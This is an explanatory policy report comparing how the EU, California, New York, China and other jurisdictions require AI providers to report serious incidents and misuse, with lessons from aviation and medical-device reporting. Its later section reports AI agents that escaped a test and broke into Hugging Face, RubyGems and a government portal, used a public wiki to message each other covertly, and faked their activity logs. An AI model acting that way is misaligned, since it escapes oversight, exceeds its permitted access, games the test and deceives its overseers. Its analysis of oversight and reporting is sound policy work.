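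The main difference is that a developer has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so putting off a formal conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, but SB 53 does not define that word.

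New York also requires developers to report imminent danger to life within 24 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer that alerts the police under this rule must still report to the state within 72 hours.

In New York, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The office can write its own rules, including ones that require more information after an incident, so developers' duties may grow without a new law.

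The final version of the RAISE Act also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not protect employees who report dangers or violations. This could matter if managers decide not to report an incident that safety staff think is reportable.

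| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Trigger | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
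| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Confidentiality | Covered by the AI Act's confidentiality rules | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law |
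| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers |
| In force | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither state law places a duty on companies that only host a model or build products with it, even when only they can see the misuse. The EU's Code partly deals with this problem by asking signatories to make it easier for users and downstream companies to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

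### One extortion case under three laws

Suppose a criminal with an ordinary paid account uses a model to break into twelve companies, several of them in the EU. The model writes malware, sorts the stolen files and drafts the ransom notes, while the criminal picks the targets and sets the ransoms. Each company pays $500,000, for a total of $6 million, and nobody is injured. The provider, which has signed the EU's Code, discovers the scheme on 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force.

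In California, the provider would not have to report any of this:

- **Theft or tampering** does not apply, because the criminal used an account and never touched the model's parameters.
- **Catastrophic harm** does not apply, because $6 million is less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold. The twelve attacks might not even count as a single incident.
- **Loss of control** does not apply, because the model did what its user asked and nobody was injured.
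- **Deception by the model** does not apply either. The criminal may have lied to the model to get past its safeguards, but the model did not deceive its developer.

New York uses the same definitions, so the answer there is the same and the shorter deadline makes no difference.

The EU case is less clear. Nobody's health suffered and no critical infrastructure stopped working. The loss of $6 million might be "serious harm to property", but the Act doesn't give a figure. If the stolen files contained personal data, the provider would also have to consider whether somebody had broken EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that this part of the definition is hard to apply, because a provider would first have to list every relevant legal obligation, work out what would infringe each one, and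 then find signs of an infringement in its own data.

The Code lists cyberattacks as a type of serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. However, the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A provider could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only when a breach also causes one of the harms in the Act. A cautious signatory would report by 6 March, but another could use this argument to justify staying silent.

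The twelve companies may also have reporting duties. Under the GDPR, a company that loses personal data normally has to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours. The authority would then know about the theft, but probably not that the thief had used an AI model.

### If a hospital stops working, or someone dies

Suppose one of the twelve victims is a hospital in Germany. The attack shuts down its computers for four days. Staff cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere, but nobody is seriously harmed.

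The EU's two-day deadline covers disruptions of critical infrastructure that are both serious and irreversible. This disruption may not count as irreversible, because the hospital recovers completely. But the provider would have to decide by 3 March, when the hospital might still be offline and nobody would know whether it would recover its records. It would be sensible to report within two days and correct the report later. In California and New York, the provider would still not have to report anything, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion.

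Suppose a patient then dies because the ambulance had to drive to a more distant hospital. The Code allows ten days to report a death, although the five-day deadline for a cyberattack would come first in this case. Deaths may get more time because their cause can take longer to establish. The words "directly or indirectly" probably cover such a death. Doctors might never know whether the patient would have survived the shorter journey, but the provider needs only a reasonable suspicion.

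The death would still not be reportable in California or New York. A single death is reportable there only if it results from theft of the model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it. When someone misuses a model through an ordinary account, the harm is reportable only if it is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses.

Even an attack that seriously injured 60 people might not meet the definition. Outside weapons cases, a model that remains under its user's control must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The criminal in this example chose the targets and set the ransoms. If that counts as oversight, the incident falls outside the definition no matter how many patients are hurt. Neither law specifies whether the person overseeing the model must have good intentions. A court might decide that legislators didn't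 mean to count a criminal's supervision of an attack as oversight, but the plain wording favours the provider.

| Facts | EU, for a provider that signed the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies extorted, nobody hurt | Probably reportable, within 5 days | Not reportable |
| Hospital offline for four days, then recovers | Probably reportable, within 5 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible | Not reportable |
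| One patient dies | Reportable, within 5 days because of the cyberattack | Not reportable |
| 60 patients seriously injured, criminal directs the attack | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| 60 patients seriously injured, model attacks without meaningful oversight | Reportable | Reportable, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| One person injured by a criminal who stole the model's parameters | Reportable, within 5 days because of the theft | Reportable, within the same periods |

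### How much misuse falls below the thresholds

California and New York law would not require providers to report most of the misuse they have made public. In its account of the Russian-speaking espionage group GTG-20006, for example, Anthropic described no deaths or injuries, and no losses near $1 billion. Influence campaigns, distillation and the surveillance platform in Mali also fit none of the four kinds of incident.

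Fraud is even further from the threshold. The fake dating agency that OpenAI reported demanded roughly $12,000 in one letter. At that amount per victim, the fraudsters would need more than 83,000 victims to take $1 billion, or about 23 years at 300 victims a month. The losses would also have to count as a single incident that the model carried out without meaningful oversight.

A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge would not qualify either. The attack killed eight people and injured 27 others, which is fewer than 50 even if every injury was serious, and the shooter used ordinary ChatGPT accounts. After a similar attack in the EU, the provider would have to report the deaths if it reasonably suspected that its model had contributed to them. But neither the EU nor the two US states would have required a report when OpenAI banned the first account. The 24-hour rules for imminent danger don't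 change this, because they apply only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

Gomez and colleagues see this need for confirmed harm as a general weakness of the EU and California rules. For example, a provider can see that its model helped someone with a biological weapon, but not what that person did next. Only one of California's four kinds of incident, deception by the model, does not require that someone was harmed, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than a user's.

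The paper also points out that neither law treats many small incidents as one reportable incident. At the peak of one wave of misuse, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual fake sexual images an hour. Each image might seem too minor to report alone, but together they did serious harm. The EU's Code allows a provider to combine several similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious on its own.

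Under California's SB 53, if the parameters of a company's most capable model were stolen, the company would not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services until the theft led to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues understate how narrow this duty is. They quote a definition under which theft that leads only to property damage can qualify, but that definition comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees are protected.

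The three laws contain little about near misses. The EU's Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories include data on near misses in their reports when the data seem connected to a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

The low coverage of everyday crime is partly deliberate. California's legislators wrote SB 53 to deal with catastrophic risks, and victims can already report extortion and fraud to the police. The number of statutory reports will therefore be a very poor measure of how much misuse there is, since California could receive no reports in a year with thousands of AI-assisted frauds and break-ins.

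### Twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China

Most other countries have weaker rules or none. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July. It lists 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, five of them from the EU. Eight jurisdictions had none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own but are covered by EU law.

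The survey checked whether each of the 27 provisions stated who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody files it. Only six set a specific deadline, and 19 stated no consequence for failing to report. Only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

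Article 55 of the AI Act requires reporting "without undue delay", which is not a fixed period, so it is not among the three. The Commission could still argue that a six-month wait was an undue delay, though a provider would find it easier to dispute that than a missed deadline. Schwab and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a duty without a fixed period can never be breached.

Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey had a binding rule in force requiring model providers to report serious incidents. The rules that do exist mostly apply to banks, public bodies or online platforms, and often use reporting channels that governments built for other purposes.

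South Korea's general AI law places binding obligations on providers of powerful models but doesn't create a way to report serious incidents. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which ask companies to tell their supervisor immediately about AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system. These guidelines are more demanding than the EU's Code in one way, because companies should report when such an incident may occur, without waiting for harm. But they cover only one industry and set no penalty. In July, Korea was consulting on a further rule for developers of high-performance AI that might fill part of the gap in reporting.

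India has as many reporting provisions as the EU, but none applies to a model's provider. Three of the five use existing systems for cyber incidents or for the liability of online platforms. Guidelines from CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, give organisations six hours to report certain events, including some attacks that used AI. In the extortion example, an Indian victim might have to report well before a provider in the EU did, but the victim would probably not know which model the attacker had used. India also plans a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without risking a penalty. It left the penalty out on purpose to encourage companies to report, whereas most of the provisions in the survey simply omit one.

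Israel adapted an existing reporting system to catch misuse directly. Its anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other financial businesses to file a report when they suspect that somebody has used generative AI or deepfakes in a suspicious transaction. Because the bank sees the payment, this could catch a dating fraud that falls below California's thresholds. The model's provider would still not learn that one of its users was a fraudster unless the authorities passed the information on.

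### China

Chinese law imposes a broader duty to report users than any of the three Western laws. The duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies in July 2023 and in effect since that August. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service must respond by, for example, warning the user or limiting or closing the account, and must keep records and report to the relevant authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing or spreading it, correct the model and report the content too.

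The extortion scheme would therefore be reportable in China even though nobody was hurt, and so would the dating fraud. The article doesn't set a minimum loss or number of victims, or a deadline. It applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

A serious drawback of this wide coverage is that providers may have to report political speech as well as fraud, because the same measures prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Another government that wanted to copy the rule would need to define illegal content much more narrowly.

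Since November 2025, China's separate rules for cybersecurity incidents have required most companies to report a sufficiently serious incident on their own networks within four hours. In the extortion example, the companies under attack would have to report, not the model's provider.

### Could US federal law override the states?

When New York completed its law in spring 2026, the United States had no equivalent federal duty to report AI incidents, and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from creating their own. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard". A separate White House policy framework called for federal law to override state laws, including those on AI development. The firm thought the California and New York laws could be prime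 targets.

Neither document cancelled the state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of April 2026, it had not obtained either one against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Lawyers were advising developers to prepare for New York's January deadline while watching for federal action.

California and New York can each designate a federal rule that is roughly as strict as its own, or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty. New York would still require copies of the reports. California would accept a federal rule that doesn't require developers to send it any reports, so its emergency office could end up with less information than it gets now. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

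A single national reporting requirement in place of the state rules would spare developers from meeting two deadlines for the same event. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, American developers might have to report a serious incident to the European Commission but not to any US government office.

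## What happened when the first incident reports reached the authorities?

The first filings known to have reached an authority under the new laws concern AI agents that misbehaved, rather than people who misused a model. They are relevant to misuse because the EU uses the same form, office and definition of a reportable incident for both kinds of event.

In the best-known case, OpenAI agents exploited a software flaw during an internal cybersecurity test in June and July 2026, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, about 700 agents took part, in effect trying to steal the answers to the test.

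Two earlier incidents became public only later. In spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. In May, OpenAI's systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

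| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI confirmed it publicly | What OpenAI sent to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May | September | No formal report, as of September |
| German wiki | Spring | 5 September | An incident report, on an undisclosed date |
| Hugging Face | June and July | July | A notification |

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models carry systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, which includes the duty to report serious incidents. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, who can sometimes see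 misuse that the model's developer can't.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The AI Office has therefore begun to ask about the kind of monitoring that finds misuse. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider for refusing to answer.

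OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on Saturday 5 September, and the Commission confirmed the following Monday that it had received a report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "Incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that a company must be precise about the measures it plans to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This fits Article 55, which also calls for corrective measures. By that standard, a provider that reported a case of misuse would probably need to say more than that it had banned the account.

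Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, and nobody has said publicly which provision OpenAI filed it under.

Later that month, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU reporting rules, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

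The Commission's questions then became more specific. OpenAI had voluntarily handed over documents, and so had Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) lists what the Commission wanted to know by late November:

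- How many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU.
- How the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.
- Whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. No formal proceedings had opened by 6 December, although some news reports had already called the October requests an investigation.

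### Did OpenAI have to report these incidents?

The answer depends on the harms listed in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and on the Act's exemption for research on models that are not yet on the market.

An incident is serious only if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The wiki incident is hard to fit under any of the listed harms. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure stopped working. No published account describes a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and chatter on an abandoned website falls far short of serious harm to property. For these reasons, Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event does not obviously meet the legal test.

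Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, also suggests why OpenAI might have filed even if the law did not require it. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company risks less by filing one. OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to expand its disclosure practices, and a narrow reading of the law would have fit poorly with that statement. It may also have wanted the goodwill of a regulator that could now fine it. The filing therefore does not show that the law required a report.

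Lawyers and analysts disagree more sharply about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the definition arguably does not cover this break-in either, because it caused none of the listed harms.

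The Hugging Face case would most plausibly qualify as "serious harm to property". The agents compromised part of the company's infrastructure, and a regulator could count damaged systems or lost data as harm to property if the damage was serious enough. The clause on fundamental rights might also apply if the agents had reached Europeans' personal data, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by escaped agents did not expose any. If the same agents had broken into another company in the same way and its staff had removed them within an hour, the safety failure at OpenAI would have been just as bad, but there might have been no harm serious enough to report.

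The Commission's guidance supports wider reporting because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding.

The Act's definition can produce odd results. The RubyGems incident disrupted a working service for four days, which is more visible damage than anyone has described at the wiki, yet the wiki incident is the one OpenAI formally reported. The Act counts a disruption only if it is "irreversible" and affects critical infrastructure. RubyGems recovered, and a library of software packages may not qualify as critical infrastructure.

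### Models that are not on the market

OpenAI could also argue that the Act's research exemption applies. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". It is therefore unclear how far the AI Office's powers reach when a model still in testing damages a real system.

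The Commission says a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This works well for a model that the company later sells, since regulators can look back at how it was developed. It is less convincing for a model that is never sold, though Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

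The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that ends inside another company's servers has had real-world effects, but OpenAI could reply that it had planned a test in a closed environment and that an escape is not a trial of any kind.

An investigation might not settle these questions. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a different violation from failing to report. All three OpenAI incidents also began before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duty to report already applied, but a company could argue that it should not be fined for a report that was due before that date.

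The dispute over research matters much less for misuse, because criminals normally use models that are already on sale. If a paying customer had used a released model to break into Hugging Face, the provider could not have relied on the exemption, but it would still have had to decide whether a break-in with no deaths and limited damage was "serious harm to property". Providers face the same question in many of the hacking cases in their threat reports.

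### California's channel

SB 53's duty to report took effect in January 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" set by the law. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The wiki incident also fell outside the law.

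Two of California's four kinds of incident come close to what happened at Hugging Face. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by the model can be reportable without injury, and independent investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. Even then, the deception would be reportable only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the quoted remark, Snow does not explain how the office judged whether it did.

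No filing with the office is public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for a report. The public can't request the reports, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators may be redacted to protect what companies consider trade secrets.

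The first official information is due on 1 January 2027, when the office must send the legislature its first annual summary. California's register of agency reports lists that date and shows no summary filed so far. The summary will cover incidents the office has "reviewed", so it could leave out any that staff are still examining. If it lists no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing reportable happened or companies failed to report.

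New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, also take effect at the start of 2027. Their reporting deadlines are shorter than California's, but their definition of a reportable incident is essentially the same. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The new laws will therefore speed up reports without requiring many more of them.

California can still look into an incident that nobody had to report. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened.

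### How long companies waited, and how the public found out

OpenAI took about four months to confirm its role in the RubyGems incident. After discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. The EU's Code avoids this problem by allowing providers to submit the first report before their analysis.

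Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests by an outside laboratory, and disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident "without undue delay" because they don't know when it filed the report. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they said anything publicly. They may have told the AI Office as soon as they knew, or only once the story was about to break. The Commission would also have to say which deadline applied, if any did.

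Companies also have a lot of discretion in how they label an event. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security incident but treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning its agents had behaved in ways it did not intend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The label can affect how quickly a company reports, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches but none for misbehaviour that causes no concrete harm.

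Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged there was no "clear standard for how to report misalignment" and promised to publish a framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that legislators should expand the existing laws. Providers have similar discretion over misuse. A company can treat a hacking campaign as a breach of its terms, ban the accounts and never examine whether the victims' losses make it a serious incident.

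The public did not learn of any of these events from a statutory report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* traces what people know about the recent incidents to independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents attacked. The European Commission confirmed the wiki report's existence only after the story had become public.

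Even the most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack, by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their findings are therefore useful evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether the company should have acted sooner.

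Outside researchers uncovered the wiki incident. The Code lists public forums among the places a provider may monitor for signs of trouble, and Hennis notes that this method could have found the agents' posts, but it is not known whether OpenAI was using it. Researchers could read the posts because the website was public, but a criminal's conversations with a model are on the provider's servers. If the provider decides not to report those conversations, outsiders are much less likely to notice.

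## How should a reporting system be designed?

Authorities can study only the misuse they hear about, and they usually depend on the provider to report it. The provider sees the suspicious conversation, judges how serious it is and decides whether to tell anyone. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". For most kinds of incident, AI developers have nearly all the early evidence and the least incentive to report it. Hospitals, banks and the police could measure the harm, but they can't see the conversation that led to it.

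Gomez and colleagues use this as an argument for compulsory reporting. A legal duty would help, but the provider would still find the cases and decide which met the definition. A good system therefore has to make honest reporting easy and give outsiders some way to discover what a company has left out.

### Lessons from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Three US reporting systems have faced similar problems.

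| | Aviation | Medical devices | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, crew and mechanics, if they choose | Manufacturers and hospitals, by law; patients and doctors, if they choose | Operators of essential services, by law |
| What they report | Unsafe events and hazards | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments |
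| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Recipient | NASA, which does not police aviation | Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the regulator | CISA, the cyber-defence agency |
| What the public sees | Anonymised reports | A database of individual reports | Combined, anonymised findings |

The aviation reporting system began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountaintop. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), by NASA's Aviation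 Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to fund a confidential system and asked NASA to run it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Staff later remove all identifying information and destroy the original. If a report reveals a hazard, the analysts alert an organisation that can fix it, because NASA has no power to order a fix. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. *Aviation Safety* (2010), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how reports pointing to a risk of midair collisions led to a new drop zone for parachutists near a Nevada airport. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

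Collecting reports is of little use if nobody looks for patterns in them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time", the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said, FlightGlobal reported. Investigators classed 85 of the cases as serious, but reviews of such near-collisions had looked at each one separately, according to Gizmodo. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review available data in its finding on the cause of the accident.

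AI misuse differs from aviation incidents in who can be expected to report it. Pilots report their own honest mistakes and share the danger with their passengers. The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations that involve no crime or accident. Under the same rule, someone who used an AI model for fraud would not qualify, and would be unlikely to report themselves. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is an employee of the provider who notices that a safeguard has failed. Anonymity is also harder in AI. Removing a name can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies run the most capable models, so a description of the incident may be enough to identify the company.

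Medical device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Compliance has been a persistent problem. In 1986, congressional auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and Congress later required hospitals to report too. In a 2025 *BMJ* paper, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports and found that at least one in eight had arrived late.

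A doctor usually knows which medical device a patient has, and engineers can often examine it, whereas the victim of a dating fraud rarely knows which AI model wrote the letters, if any did. Blocking a fraudster may also lead them to look for a way around the block, a problem that doesn't arise when a device is repaired.

The cybersecurity system is the newest. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 but left the details to CISA, which proposed rules in 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for final ones, so at the end of 2025 there was still no compulsory reporting under the Act to evaluate. The main evidence concerns cost. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an estimate that handling the reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be much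 larger, but estimates of what cyber incidents cost vary widely.

Under this law, the victim of an attack reports it, often without knowing whether the attacker used AI. An authority that also received the provider's report could match the two reports by internet address or malware, which would reduce the detection asymmetry.

### Compulsory or voluntary?

Compulsory reporting stops a company from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet while its competitors admit to problems. Voluntary reporting can capture events that lawmakers did not foresee, and people who choose to report may explain more than a lawyer filling in a required form.

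Neither mandatory nor voluntary reporting has worked well alone. Device makers file reports late even though the law requires them to report. In aviation, GAO found that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment had kept some airlines, especially smaller ones, out of the FAA's voluntary programmes.

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. They would start with a narrow set of harms, because systems with very broad criteria have been flooded with unimportant reports. The agency would then review the criteria regularly and perhaps have the power to widen them. This combination has the best support from experience elsewhere, but the power to widen the criteria is essential for covering misuse, since California's current thresholds exclude nearly all of it.

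They also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. Exempting reports of misuse would be a mistake, because testers can't foresee everything criminals will do with a model, and developers find out what the tests missed from reports of real use.

### Punish or protect those who report?

People who expect punishment have good reason not to report an incident, but a company that can escape every penalty by filing a report has less reason to prevent the next one. The FAA compromises by recording the violation but waiving the fine or suspension. It waives the penalty only for people with no violation in the previous five years.

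A written promise of protection may not overcome employees' fear of reporting. At a hearing on the Washington collision, an NTSB investigator said that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Employees can also misunderstand the limits of the protection. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* reports that auditors found employees in a separate programme, which airlines run with the FAA, mistook its protection for an amnesty. American and Delta had earlier left that programme over concerns that pilots were being punished for what they disclosed.

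The cyber-incident law offers a better model for companies. Regulators can't base an enforcement action solely on a company's report, but they can act on evidence from elsewhere. CISA can also subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. A similar rule for AI misuse would let a provider promptly admit that its safeguards had failed without that admission alone being grounds for enforcement, while a provider that concealed the failure would face a penalty.

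### Public, confidential or anonymised?

Publishing reports lets outsiders check them and warns people who may be at risk. But a full report on misuse might contain a working jailbreak, private conversations or details from which suspects could learn how investigators found them. Companies are also likely to be more candid with an authority that can keep their reports confidential.

Secrecy can keep safety data from people who need it, even inside government. In *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors had limited access to confidential data from airlines. The inspector general later found that the programme had made progress, according to HSToday. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some medical device manufacturers report more than a million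 incidents outside its public database. Doctors who searched the database for problems with a device could not have known that those records were missing. The FDA then ended the arrangement and released the data.

A sensible compromise is to give the authority the full report and publish a shorter version once the provider has fixed the weakness. Anonymity is hard to preserve among so few companies, so delaying publication may offer more protection than leaving out the company's name would.

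An authority can also publish what it did with the reports without revealing their contents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists six criteria for judging a country's system, one of which is whether official records show that the authorities received or handled specific AI incidents. A yearly table of reports received, investigations opened and fixes ordered would partly meet this criterion and show whether the authority was reading the reports.

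### Should near misses count?

The TWA crash is a strong argument for near-miss reporting, because a warning to all airlines after the first crew's escape might have saved the second crew. Gomez and colleagues found no binding rules that require near-miss reports for AI. Gekker and colleagues propose standard ways to describe and classify near misses, along with rules to protect sensitive information.

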